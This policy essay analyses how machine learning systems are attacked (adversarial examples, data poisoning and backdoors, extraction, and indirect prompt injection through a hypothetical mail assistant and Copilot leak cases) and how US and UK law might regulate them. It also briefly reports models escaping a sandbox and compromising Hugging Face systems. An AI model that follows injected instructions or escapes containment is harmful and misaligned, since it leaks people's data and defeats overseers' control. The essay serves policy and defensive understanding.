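# Regulating security vulnerabilities in deployed machine learning systems

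## How machine learning systems are attacked and why they are hard to repair

Machine learning systems filter mail, compare faces with identity documents, recognise road signs and answer questions about a company's files. Attackers can often make these systems fail by altering their inputs, corrupting their training data, or hiding instructions in documents they will later process. A machine learning vulnerability is a weakness in the trained model, or in the product around it, that makes such an attack possible. Lawmakers, regulators and scholars disagree about how the law should treat these vulnerabilities. One camp would leave them to existing law and voluntary standards. Another would require security before a product goes on sale, a third would make someone pay when harm occurs, and a fourth thinks the flaws must first become visible to people outside the companies that own the systems.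 Some of the disagreement is about law and economics, but much of it stems from technical facts, above all that many machine learning vulnerabilities cannot be completely repaired.

### From a trained model to a product

Unlike a conventional program, a machine learning model does not follow rules written by a programmer. Its developer starts with a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. For a spam filter, the examples are messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". A large language model trains on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. An engineer can inspect every parameter of the finished model and still be unable to predict how it will respond to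 an untried input.

Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, use "model" only for the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for the model together with the software that prepares its inputs, the sensors, the logical rules and the hardware. Their report came from a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) convened with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and this is more common with models that generate text or images.

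A hypothetical but ordinary office mail assistant involves five parties. A developer trains a large language model and rents out access to it. An integrator, a company that sells office software, connects the model to a mail program, writes its standing instructions, and gives it tools to search mailboxes, open shared files and send messages. (EU law calls the maker of an AI system its "provider".) A deployer, here a small accounting firm, buys the assistant and decides which folders it may search. A user, one of the firm's bookkeepers, asks it every morning to summarise her new mail. The firm's clients, whose tax records are in those folders, had no say in these arrangements.

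### The main attacks

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duty. The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, make it produce wrong results, or obtain private information. For generative systems it adds a fourth aim, which is to get around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

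An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. An altered photograph may look unchanged to a person, while the model puts it in a different category. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give the wrong answer the attacker wants. Someone who has a copy of the model's parameters can treat this search as an optimisation problem. Someone who can only send inputs and see answers needs longer, but recent methods typically take under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attack also works on physical objects. For example, researchers have misled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a team that fooled three image networks by changing one pixel per image.

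Fraudsters tend to use cruder methods than the mathematically optimal attack. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, some with masks, some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. When researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, mostly made by cropping, masking or blurring an image. Vassilev and colleagues report all three cases, which suggest that a defence against the optimal attack may miss the attacks fraudsters use.

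Data poisoning attacks a model while it is still learning. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. In a stealthier version, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that carry a small mark, the trigger, and a false label. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, but large models draw on so many public sources that nobody controls all of their data. A backdoor can also survive further training by a downstream firm. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters as they often can open-source code, so an integrator may pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

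Extraction attacks copy a model or reveal information about its training data. An attacker who sends many queries to a model with secret parameters can build a working imitation of it, then study the imitation for other weaknesses. Learning only that a person's record was in the training data can reveal private information, such as a diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Language models can also repeat parts of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain models revealed items such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong person.

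Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for the mail assistant. The attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user is the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

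Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets what a visitor types as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token from a stretch of text. Engineers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside content as data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but they do not make the model itself separate instructions from data. He therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that designers should limit what a fooled model can do. For instance, an assistant should not have access to privileged tools while it is processing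 mail from strangers. Companies that sell such products have reached a similar view. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### The attack on the mail assistant

A stranger sends the bookkeeper a message that contains instructions for the assistant. She never opens it. The next morning she asks for her usual summary, and the assistant fetches the new mail. The prompt now contains both her request and the stranger's text, and the model follows the stranger's instructions. It searches the shared folders for tax records and sends them to the stranger's address.

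The assistant used only permissions it legitimately had, and nobody stole a password. The developer had trained a model that cannot reliably tell its user's words from a stranger's. The integrator had given that model private files, incoming mail from anyone, and a way to send data out. The accounting firm had opened its client folders to the assistant, and the bookkeeper had asked an ordinary question. The stranger was the only one who meant harm and is probably beyond the reach of the law.

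According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had already explored making a mail program's model forward messages to an attacker's inbox by early 2025. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold office assistant, leak data, a year after an earlier leak in the same product, EchoLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the target did not have to open the message or click on anything. The assistant retrieved the message while handling a legitimate request, and the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells AI security products and so has a reason to publicise such findings, but Microsoft's patches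 are strong evidence that the flaws were real. Cato knew of no real attack that used them.

Reports described two other leaks in that product in 2026. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another chain of flaws, which the security company Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched on its own servers.

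It is much harder to say how often criminals use prompt injection. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues found that the research organisation MITRE listed 15 attacks on AI systems, of which only the corruption of Tay was a real-world attack of a type that researchers had studied. Musser and colleagues thought the list was a severe undercount. By 2026, Google's researchers were finding planted instructions on the public web. They searched a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that they found pranks, search engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. However, a web crawl does not cover private mailboxes, so it gives little indication of how many hostile messages they contain.

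### Four differences from ordinary software flaws

An engineer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and sending the correction to every customer. Musser and colleagues identify four ways in which machine learning vulnerabilities differ from this pattern.

Vulnerabilities in machine learning systems arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict them before fully training the model. Testing afterwards helps less than it would with a conventional program, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

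Machine learning systems differ from ordinary software most consequentially for law in how hard they are to repair. To remove a flaw from a model, the developer may have to retrain it at considerable expense, and retraining may fail to remove the flaw, introduce new ones, or make the model worse at its normal work. Vassilev and colleagues report the same tension between robustness and accuracy, and attackers have broken many of the proposed defences. Flaws in the product around the model are easier to fix. An integrator can filter inputs or remove a permission, and Microsoft closed the ReLeak paths. If David C is right, though, closing one path leaves the model as easy to confuse as before, and someone may find another. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to respond by keeping systems with known vulnerabilities online and managing the risk. Administrators of ordinary software sometimes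 do this too when a patch is troublesome to install, but for a machine learning system there may be no patch.

Many of these flaws are also short-lived or specific to one context. Some organisations retrain their models continually on new data, and some run many locally adapted copies of one central model, so an attack that works on one version may fail on another, and so may the defence against it. However, Dempsey warns that an exploit developed on one model may work on several others, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of attacks that are developed on a substitute model and then used against the real target. An update may well stop a particular hostile input from working, but the general method behind it is more likely to survive.

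Finally, people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues mention someone who wears sunglasses to make it harder for a face recognition system to recognise them. This resembles an adversarial example, because the person has altered the input and the system performs worse, but people also wear sunglasses just because it is sunny.

Musser and colleagues adopt a definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Whether sunglasses that fool a camera expose a vulnerability therefore depends on what the camera is there to prevent. If it guards a phone and the policy is that only the owner gets in, an owner who cannot unlock the phone while wearing sunglasses is inconvenienced, but the policy is intact. If the camera watches a shop door for people on a list, the same sunglasses defeat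 a policy of spotting everyone on the list, but not a policy of spotting only those who come in with their faces uncovered, and a human guard might have missed the person too.

Eyewear can also produce clear violations. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, which would let a stranger into a phone that unlocks by face recognition. They also cite researchers who poisoned face recognition models so that physical objects such as sunglasses triggered a backdoor. This weakness exists before anyone walks up to the camera, and an innocent wearer could trigger it.

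The glasses alone therefore do not show whether the system has a vulnerability, and a legal duty to deal with "vulnerabilities" needs some statement of what the system is supposed to prevent. The main public catalogue of software flaws generally leaves that judgement to the product's owner. Musser and colleagues note that the owner may be hard to identify when one organisation holds the original model and another holds the adapted version. The mail assistant is an easier case on this point because an accounting firm does not need to write down that strangers may not read its clients' tax records.

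Dempsey still treats machine learning vulnerabilities as, in key ways, a subset of ordinary cyber vulnerabilities. The workshop's participants did not think the differences were strong enough to justify a separate set of processes for handling them.

### Errors, misuse and AI systems that attack

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send a file to Anna Berg, and it picks a different Anna Berg from the address book. The client is as badly off as after an attack, but this is an ordinary error, which Vassilev and colleagues leave outside their taxonomy. The distinction matters because a good average record in honest use is weak evidence of security. An assistant that misdirects one file in a million by accident might misdirect every file it can reach once an attacker has found the right message.

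Misuse is different because the user is the wrongdoer. Here the bookkeeper herself talks the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter that its maker had tried to prevent it from writing. The NIST taxonomy counts techniques for getting round such restrictions as attacks on the system, but the victim is somebody outside, whereas the prompt injection harms the user and her firm's clients. A legislator who wants to deal with misuse has to decide how far a maker should answer for what its customers do on purpose.

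An AI system can also be used to attack other systems. If a criminal directs a model to search a hospital's network for openings, the model is doing what its operator wants, and the vulnerability is in the hospital's software. The distinction is less clear in an example from Vassilev and colleagues, in which a malicious email instructs a mail program's model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the prompt spreads like a worm. The assistant is then attacking others, but only because it was attacked first, and the vulnerability that needs attention is still in the assistant.

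### Rules before harm and liability after it

The law can deal with the mail assistant before or after it causes harm. A rule that applies before harm requires the integrator, or one of the other parties, to take precautions whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as testing the product against known attacks or keeping mail from strangers away from powerful tools. A regulator can enforce such a rule without waiting for someone to be harmed. The strictest form is a pre-market requirement, which a company must meet before it may sell the product or put it into use. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that the United States had cybersecurity duties of this general kind for certain sectors and types of data, including health records, financial information and critical infrastructure, but no comprehensive law for the vast majority of companies.

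Liability applies after harm has occurred, as when a client whose tax records have leaked sues for compensation. To prove negligence, the client must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. Contract law may help the accounting firm, which bought the assistant from the integrator and can rely on the integrator's promises, but the client bought nothing from the integrator and received no such promises.

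Regulation and liability both have to deal with the difficulty of repairing these systems. Regulators must write rules before anyone knows what the next attack will look like. A judge sees the attack that occurred, but only if the client notices the leak, traces it to the assistant and finds a defendant who can pay. If nobody can build a language model that is immune to prompt injection, neither a regulator nor a judge can sensibly demand one. The regulator must instead decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the judge must decide afterwards whether that risk was anybody's fault or made the product defective. A legislature can also link regulation and liability through a safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it has met stated conditions. An integrator that had restricted the assistant's tools as the rule required could then cite this in its defence if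 the client sued.

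## The case for relying on existing law and voluntary standards

A security law for machine learning has to specify what companies must do, and engineers do not yet agree on that. People who would rely on existing law see this as a reason to wait. They argue that courts and regulators can already pursue careless companies under general rules, and that other companies learn a little more from each case about what care requires. Standards bodies can also publish the best current practice and revise it when someone finds a way to defeat it, which is much easier than amending a statute.

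The state of the research partly supports relying on existing law and voluntary standards. Musser and colleagues report that, by some counts, less than 1 percent of academic AI research dealt with attacks on machine learning, and much of that work assumed attackers with unrealistic powers, such as control over single pixels. Nobody knew how well a general defence could work against several types of attack. A law based on this research might have made ID.me spend money on defending against pixel attacks when fraudsters were using masks and wigs.

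A general duty of reasonable care adapts better, because what counts as reasonable changes with what people know. In 2021 the integrator of the mail assistant could fairly have argued that it had never heard of prompt injection. After years of public warnings it no longer can, and this change didn't require amending any law.

Another argument against new rules is their cost. In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, Fatima warns policymakers against "hindering innovation through excessive precaution". She recommends that they provide guidance and resources, with extra help for start-ups, which rely on outside data and have little money for defences. Small sellers would feel the cost of a new rule most, but by her account their products are also among the easiest to attack.

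### What the CSET workshop recommended

The participants in the 2022 CSET workshop did not think it appropriate "at this time" to call for comprehensive legislation on liability for vulnerabilities in AI systems, because they understood the existing law too poorly to know whether it needed major changes. Musser and colleagues list many laws and rules that already bear on AI, including consumer protection, contract, negligence, product liability, government procurement rules and the disclosure duties of listed companies. They would extend and adapt cybersecurity law instead of regulating AI security as a separate topic.

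A single regime is appealing in cases like the mail assistant, whose leak involves both the model and the permissions around it. Under two separate regimes, lawyers would have to argue about which part of the product had failed.

The workshop wanted agencies to do more with their existing powers. It recommended that every US agency with authority over cybersecurity explain how AI vulnerabilities fit within that authority and write concrete guidance on minimum security. Musser and colleagues found the guidance at the time vague. A 2019 executive order had already told federal agencies to document any authority they might have over AI systems, but many declined to respond or gave very superficial answers.

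These recommendations reflect expert opinion from before ChatGPT's release and before software companies began connecting language models to people's mailboxes. The report's contributors included staff of Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepMind, who had an interest in avoiding new liability, alongside academics and civil servants. They also expected attacks to become more common, so they may well have meant their advice to apply only "at this time".

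### How the Federal Trade Commission acts on poor security

In the United States, this view depends mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The section does not mention computers, but the agency has used it in scores of cases against companies that failed to protect consumer data.

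An FTC case usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents or testimony. If the commissioners think a company has broken the law, they vote to issue a complaint. Most companies then settle by accepting a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and requires a security programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order.

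Deception is the simpler charge. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) explains that the FTC defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Advertisers must also have evidence for a claim before they make it. The ban on deception covers demonstrations as well as words, and the FTC once pursued Campbell's for putting marbles in a bowl of soup to make it seem to hold more vegetables.

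The FTC has applied the same reasoning to security. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised to keep customers' information private and then revealed the email addresses of subscribers to a reminder service for Prozac users. In 2013 it settled with TRENDnet after hackers posted live video from nearly 700 of the home cameras the company had sold as "secure".

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Since 1994 the statute has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2005 the agency charged BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of stores, with unfairness because its weak security had let thieves copy customers' payment cards. BJ's had not misled anyone about its security.

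### Deception and unfairness in the mail assistant

Suppose the integrator advertises that its assistant "keeps your files safe from outsiders". It has no evidence for this claim, because it knows, or should know, that no developer can promise a model immune to prompt injection. Musser and colleagues expect companies to face charges when foreseeable vulnerabilities undermine their claims about their models. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in other cases, so it could act on behalf of the accounting firm.

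A cautious integrator would avoid the problem by promising nothing. Even then it might face a charge of deception by omission. Hartzog quotes a list of practices that the FTC has found deceptive, which includes selling "systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures". However, a warning in the product's documentation could answer that charge while leaving the assistant just as easy to fool.

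The unfairness test applies to the product itself. Stolen tax records can lead to identity theft, which is a substantial injury. A flaw like ReLeak is a harder case because researchers found it before anyone was known to have exploited it. The FTC would have to show that injury was likely, and there is little evidence about how often criminals use prompt injection.

Whether the injury was avoidable depends on who suffered it. The accounting firm chose which folders to open to the assistant, so the integrator could argue that the firm might have chosen fewer. The clients had no such choice, and most would not have known that the assistant existed. In an earlier spyware case, the FTC reasoned that consumers could not reasonably avoid surveillance that was invisible to them. It also does not seem to matter that the clients had bought nothing from the integrator. The FTC also charged CyberSpy,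 which sold spyware and showed its customers how to install it on other people's computers, even though the people under surveillance had bought nothing from CyberSpy. However, CyberSpy had deliberately helped its customers spy, while the integrator was at worst careless.

The remaining step is to weigh the product's harms against its benefits. The FTC can compare the mail assistant with a safer version, such as one that cannot send anything out while it is reading mail from strangers. It does not need to prove that the world would be better off without mail assistants.

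Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 firms use the assistant, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a leak, and a leak costs its victims $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the restriction would prevent nearly all of these leaks and costs each firm $20 a year in lost convenience, the total cost is $200,000, and omitting the restriction looks unfair. At $100 per firm, the cost is $1 million, and the integrator has a good defence. The result depends heavily on the probability of a leak, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. Still, an engineer could help to apply the test, and a model doesn't have to be perfect to pass.

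### Tricking a system and breaking into it

FTC security cases developed around attackers who break into systems. The stranger who fooled the mail assistant did not break into anything, so it is unclear whether the same law applies. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), written by a group of lawyers and computer scientists, argues that a company's failure to anticipate tricking is as irresponsible or "unfair" as inadequate security in general.

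One argument for relying on existing law is that tricking a machine learning system can achieve the same ends as hacking. A thief can steal private records by breaking into a database or by reconstructing them from a model trained on them. A saboteur can take a service down by flooding it with traffic or by poisoning its training data. If the FTC makes companies guard against only one kind of attack, they will underspend on defending against the other.

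One of their hypothetical cases is similar to the mail assistant case. An abusive man buys a local television advertisement and hides in it a sound that means nothing to people but that a voice assistant treats as a command. His former partner's assistant picks up the sound and posts her location on social media. He has used the device's normal voice control and has not bypassed any security measure. It is hard to see why the maker's duty to her should depend on whether he bypassed one.

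Calo and colleagues saw a tension in their own position, because they also warned that stretching anti-hacking law to cover tricking could frighten off legitimate researchers. They suggested that the FTC could treat weak resilience to *known* attacks on machine learning as its own category of unfairness, without deciding that tricking is hacking. Under that standard, a company would not be at fault for an attack that nobody had thought of, but an integrator that ignored prompt injection in 2026 could be. They left open how much resilience is enough, recommending scrutiny of systems that are "too easy (whatever that comes to mean)" to trick. They also observed that the FTC's security cases had always involved exposed personal information, so the agency's record is a better guide to assistants that leak such information than to cars that misread signs.

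Hartzog argues more broadly that the FTC should be the lead regulator of consumer robots, a term he stretches to include some software. He wants a "light but steady" response from an agency that has an established body of law, generally defers to industry standards and avoids sudden changes in policy. Section 5 would cover problems that no specific rule addresses, and other agencies would still be involved.

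Deferring to industry standards works well when an industry has settled on a good practice. With prompt injection, the common practice so far has been to sell the assistant, add filters and block each attack path as researchers find it. An agency that deferred to this practice would require very little. The FTC's recent history also shows that a steady approach from the agency is less certain than it looked in 2015.

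### The FTC and the states in 2026

In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that punishing the maker of a general tool because other people might misuse it stretched the agency's power. By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chair and the FTC had vacated the order, although the statute had not changed.

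In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes how quickly state officials responded. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's followed on 30 September. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging an unfair business practice.

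The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies when OpenAI made its disclosure, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also report that the investigation began before the incident, and add that it covers METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The incident therefore did not cause the investigation, though the formal demands came after it. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, which would matter for an unfairness charge, and for marketing materials and privacy policies, which would matter for a deception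 charge. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These steps all come before any lawsuit.

At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan. He said Congress might consider new powers if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient, but it should not listen only to the established companies about how to regulate them. He has accused AI firms of frightening the public to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

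On liability, he mainly argued that a company is responsible for what its AI agents do. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will now need detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. That is sensible advice, but it is a lawyer's prediction based on conference remarks and has no legal force.

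In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems without an outsider having tricked the models. The investigations therefore reveal little about how the FTC would treat a company after an attacker tricked its own product. They do show that federal and state officials can demand a company's records on security and safeguards under existing laws, and officials could demand the same records after a mail assistant leaked data.

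Ferguson's comparison with tools works when a company gives its own agent a task, but it is less helpful for the mail assistant. In a prompt injection, a stranger instructs the tool, so an integrator could use the comparison to argue that the stranger alone is to blame. The better reply is that the integrator built a tool that follows instructions from anyone who can email it, which is an unfairness argument about poor design.

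### Voluntary standards and their status

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The steps it recommends to developers and operators include considering likely attacks, keeping track of their models and data, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary. It is not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, so following it gives a company no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

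One provision of the code fits the mail assistant well. Under it, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone should have assessed the risk of each. An integrator that took this seriously would think hard about giving the assistant both client files and a way to send them out. But it could also reply that customers buy the assistant to send messages, and nothing in the provision would contradict that.

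In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions by themselves. It listed indirect prompt injection among the risks. In February it launched an initiative to develop standards for agents. At that stage it was collecting evidence and had not set requirements. Musser and colleagues had already urged governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits, so that someone could check whether a given model was secure.

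Voluntary standards can still acquire legal force. A customer can write one into a contract, and a company that falsely advertises compliance has deceived its customers. A regulator can also cite a published standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own development, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could also act against any that broke it. Walker notes, though, that the rules they accepted were similar to what they were already doing. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

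### Contested authority and few rulings

The obvious weakness in this view is that the FTC's authority over security is less certain than its record of settlements suggests. Two federal appeals courts have examined that authority closely.

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the company argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The court disagreed and held that poor security can be an unfair practice. It also held that Wyndham had fair notice of what the law might require, citing the FTC's published guidance and earlier complaints. The ruling is the best evidence that companies can learn what to do from cases and voluntary guidance. It would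 also help against a company that built a model into its product and blamed a breach entirely on the attacker.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), by contrast, the court ruled against the FTC. A file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients had leaked from LabMD, a medical laboratory, through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court assumed without deciding that the poor security was unfair, but threw out the order because the order did not specify what LabMD had to do or stop doing. The FTC has since written more specific orders. An order to make a machine learning model "reasonably robust" might well fail in the same way, whereas an order to keep an assistant from sending files while it reads outside mail would be specific enough to enforce. Judges may also give the FTC's reading of the statute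 less weight, since in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous laws.

Private lawsuits have done little to fill the gap. Musser and colleagues describe a "near total absence" of cybersecurity cases that courts have decided on the merits. Plaintiffs often cannot show the kind of injury that federal courts require to hear a claim, and other court-made liability doctrines block many of the remaining claims. This is a problem for people who want the law to develop case by case, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and leaves the legal question open. In 2023, Musser and colleagues knew of no FTC case that directly treated deploying a vulnerable AI system as a violation.

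The gap is widest for companies that promise nothing. The FTC can easily pursue an integrator that makes claims about its security, since nobody seriously disputes the agency's power over false advertising. If the integrator makes no such claims, the FTC has to rely mainly on its disputed power over unfair practices, and it usually cannot impose a fine for the first offence. A company might therefore find it cheaper to remove security claims from its website than to redesign its product.

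## The case for requiring security before sale

Under a pre-market requirement, the integrator would have to secure its mail assistant before selling it, whatever its website said about security.

Supporters of such requirements argue that buyers cannot judge security for themselves. The accounting firm can try two mail assistants for a week and compare their summaries, speed and price, but it cannot tell which one would hand its client folders to a stranger, because both behave the same way until somebody attacks them. An integrator that keeps outside mail away from powerful tools has to charge more or offer less convenience for a benefit its customers cannot observe, so a competitor that skips the work can undercut it.

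Even a firm that could tell a secure assistant from an insecure one would probably buy too little security, because most of the harm from a leak falls on its clients. In the illustrative figures from the FTC's unfairness test, leaks cost an average of $50 per firm each year and the restriction that prevents them costs $20, so the restriction is worth having. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of the loss, it would be paying $20 to save $5. Its clients might be willing to pay the difference, but they don't buy the assistant.

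Supporters also argue that flaws are much easier to prevent than to remove. A model acquires many of its weaknesses during training, and by the time someone finds them, thousands of customers may depend on the product. The argument is strong for poisoned training data, since a backdoor can survive later training. It is weaker for prompt injection, because nobody knows how to train that weakness out of a model, even before sale. An integrator can restrict the tools around the model, but it can often do that after sale too, as Microsoft did when it closed the ReLeak paths.

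### Comiter's compliance programmes and MITRE's assurance cases

Comiter (2019), in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, made an early proposal to require security before sale. He called for "AI security compliance" programmes modelled on the rules for businesses that handle payment cards. He argued that attacks on AI exploit limits in the learning algorithms themselves, which nobody could fix at the time, and that planning for attacks before deployment is better than repairing systems afterwards.

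Under Comiter's proposal, an organisation would carry out a suitability test before building an AI system. The test would cover how much value the system adds, how easy it is to attack, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The results would determine how much to rely on AI, from full autonomy, through use with human oversight, to no use at all. Comiter's example is a social network's filter for extremist content. He concludes that AI is still suitable there even though attackers can fool the filter, because a fooled filter leaves the network no worse off than having none, and people could not check that much material by hand.

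The mail assistant does worse on this test. Without it, the stranger's message would have sat unread in the bookkeeper's inbox, so a fooled assistant leaves the firm worse off than having none. An obvious alternative is for the bookkeeper to read her own mail. A more limited product would probably do better on the test, perhaps one that asks her to approve every outgoing message.

The rest of the programme covers the system's whole life. The operator would check whether an adversary could have tampered with the training data, protect datasets and models as carefully as passwords, and watch for signs of probing, such as a user submitting the same image a hundred times. It would also prepare a response plan and record which systems share which data, so that if it discovered a poisoned dataset, it would know at once which other models were affected. Comiter also wanted to apply the suitability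 test to systems already in use, and to take some offline until their operators had fixed them.

He would have made compliance mandatory for government uses, for companies selling AI to the government, and for high-risk private uses such as self-driving cars, and optional elsewhere. Because complete protection was impossible, he asked only for "reasonable efforts", and he thought regulators might be more lenient after an attack if a company had done the test in good faith. This is close to the negligence standard, except that the company has to work out and record its reasoning before anyone gets hurt.

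Comiter acknowledged that keeping data and models secret makes attacks harder but also makes it harder for outsiders to check a system for bias, so he suggested audits by a trusted third party. He also expected companies to argue that their products were not high-risk. A company could also answer all five questions, decide that the risk was acceptable and sell the product unchanged. In most areas he gave regulators a supportive role, so nobody would necessarily challenge the company's decision.

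MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) calls for more proof, recommending that any AI regulation require an "assurance case" before deployment. This is a documented argument that a system has certain critical properties in a given setting, made up of explicit claims, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. For the mail assistant, one claim might be that nothing in an incoming message can make it send a file outside the firm. If the only evidence were that the assistant had resisted 500 known attacks, a reviewer could object that it might still fail against a new one. A design that switches off sending while the assistant reads outside mail would be much better evidence.

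MITRE would hold AI components to the ordinary requirements for software and to further ones specific to AI. It also wants regulators to examine how components interact, because experience with safety-critical software suggests that accidents come more often from bad interactions than from the failure of one part. The mail assistant's leak is an example, because it requires several functions that are each useful on their own.

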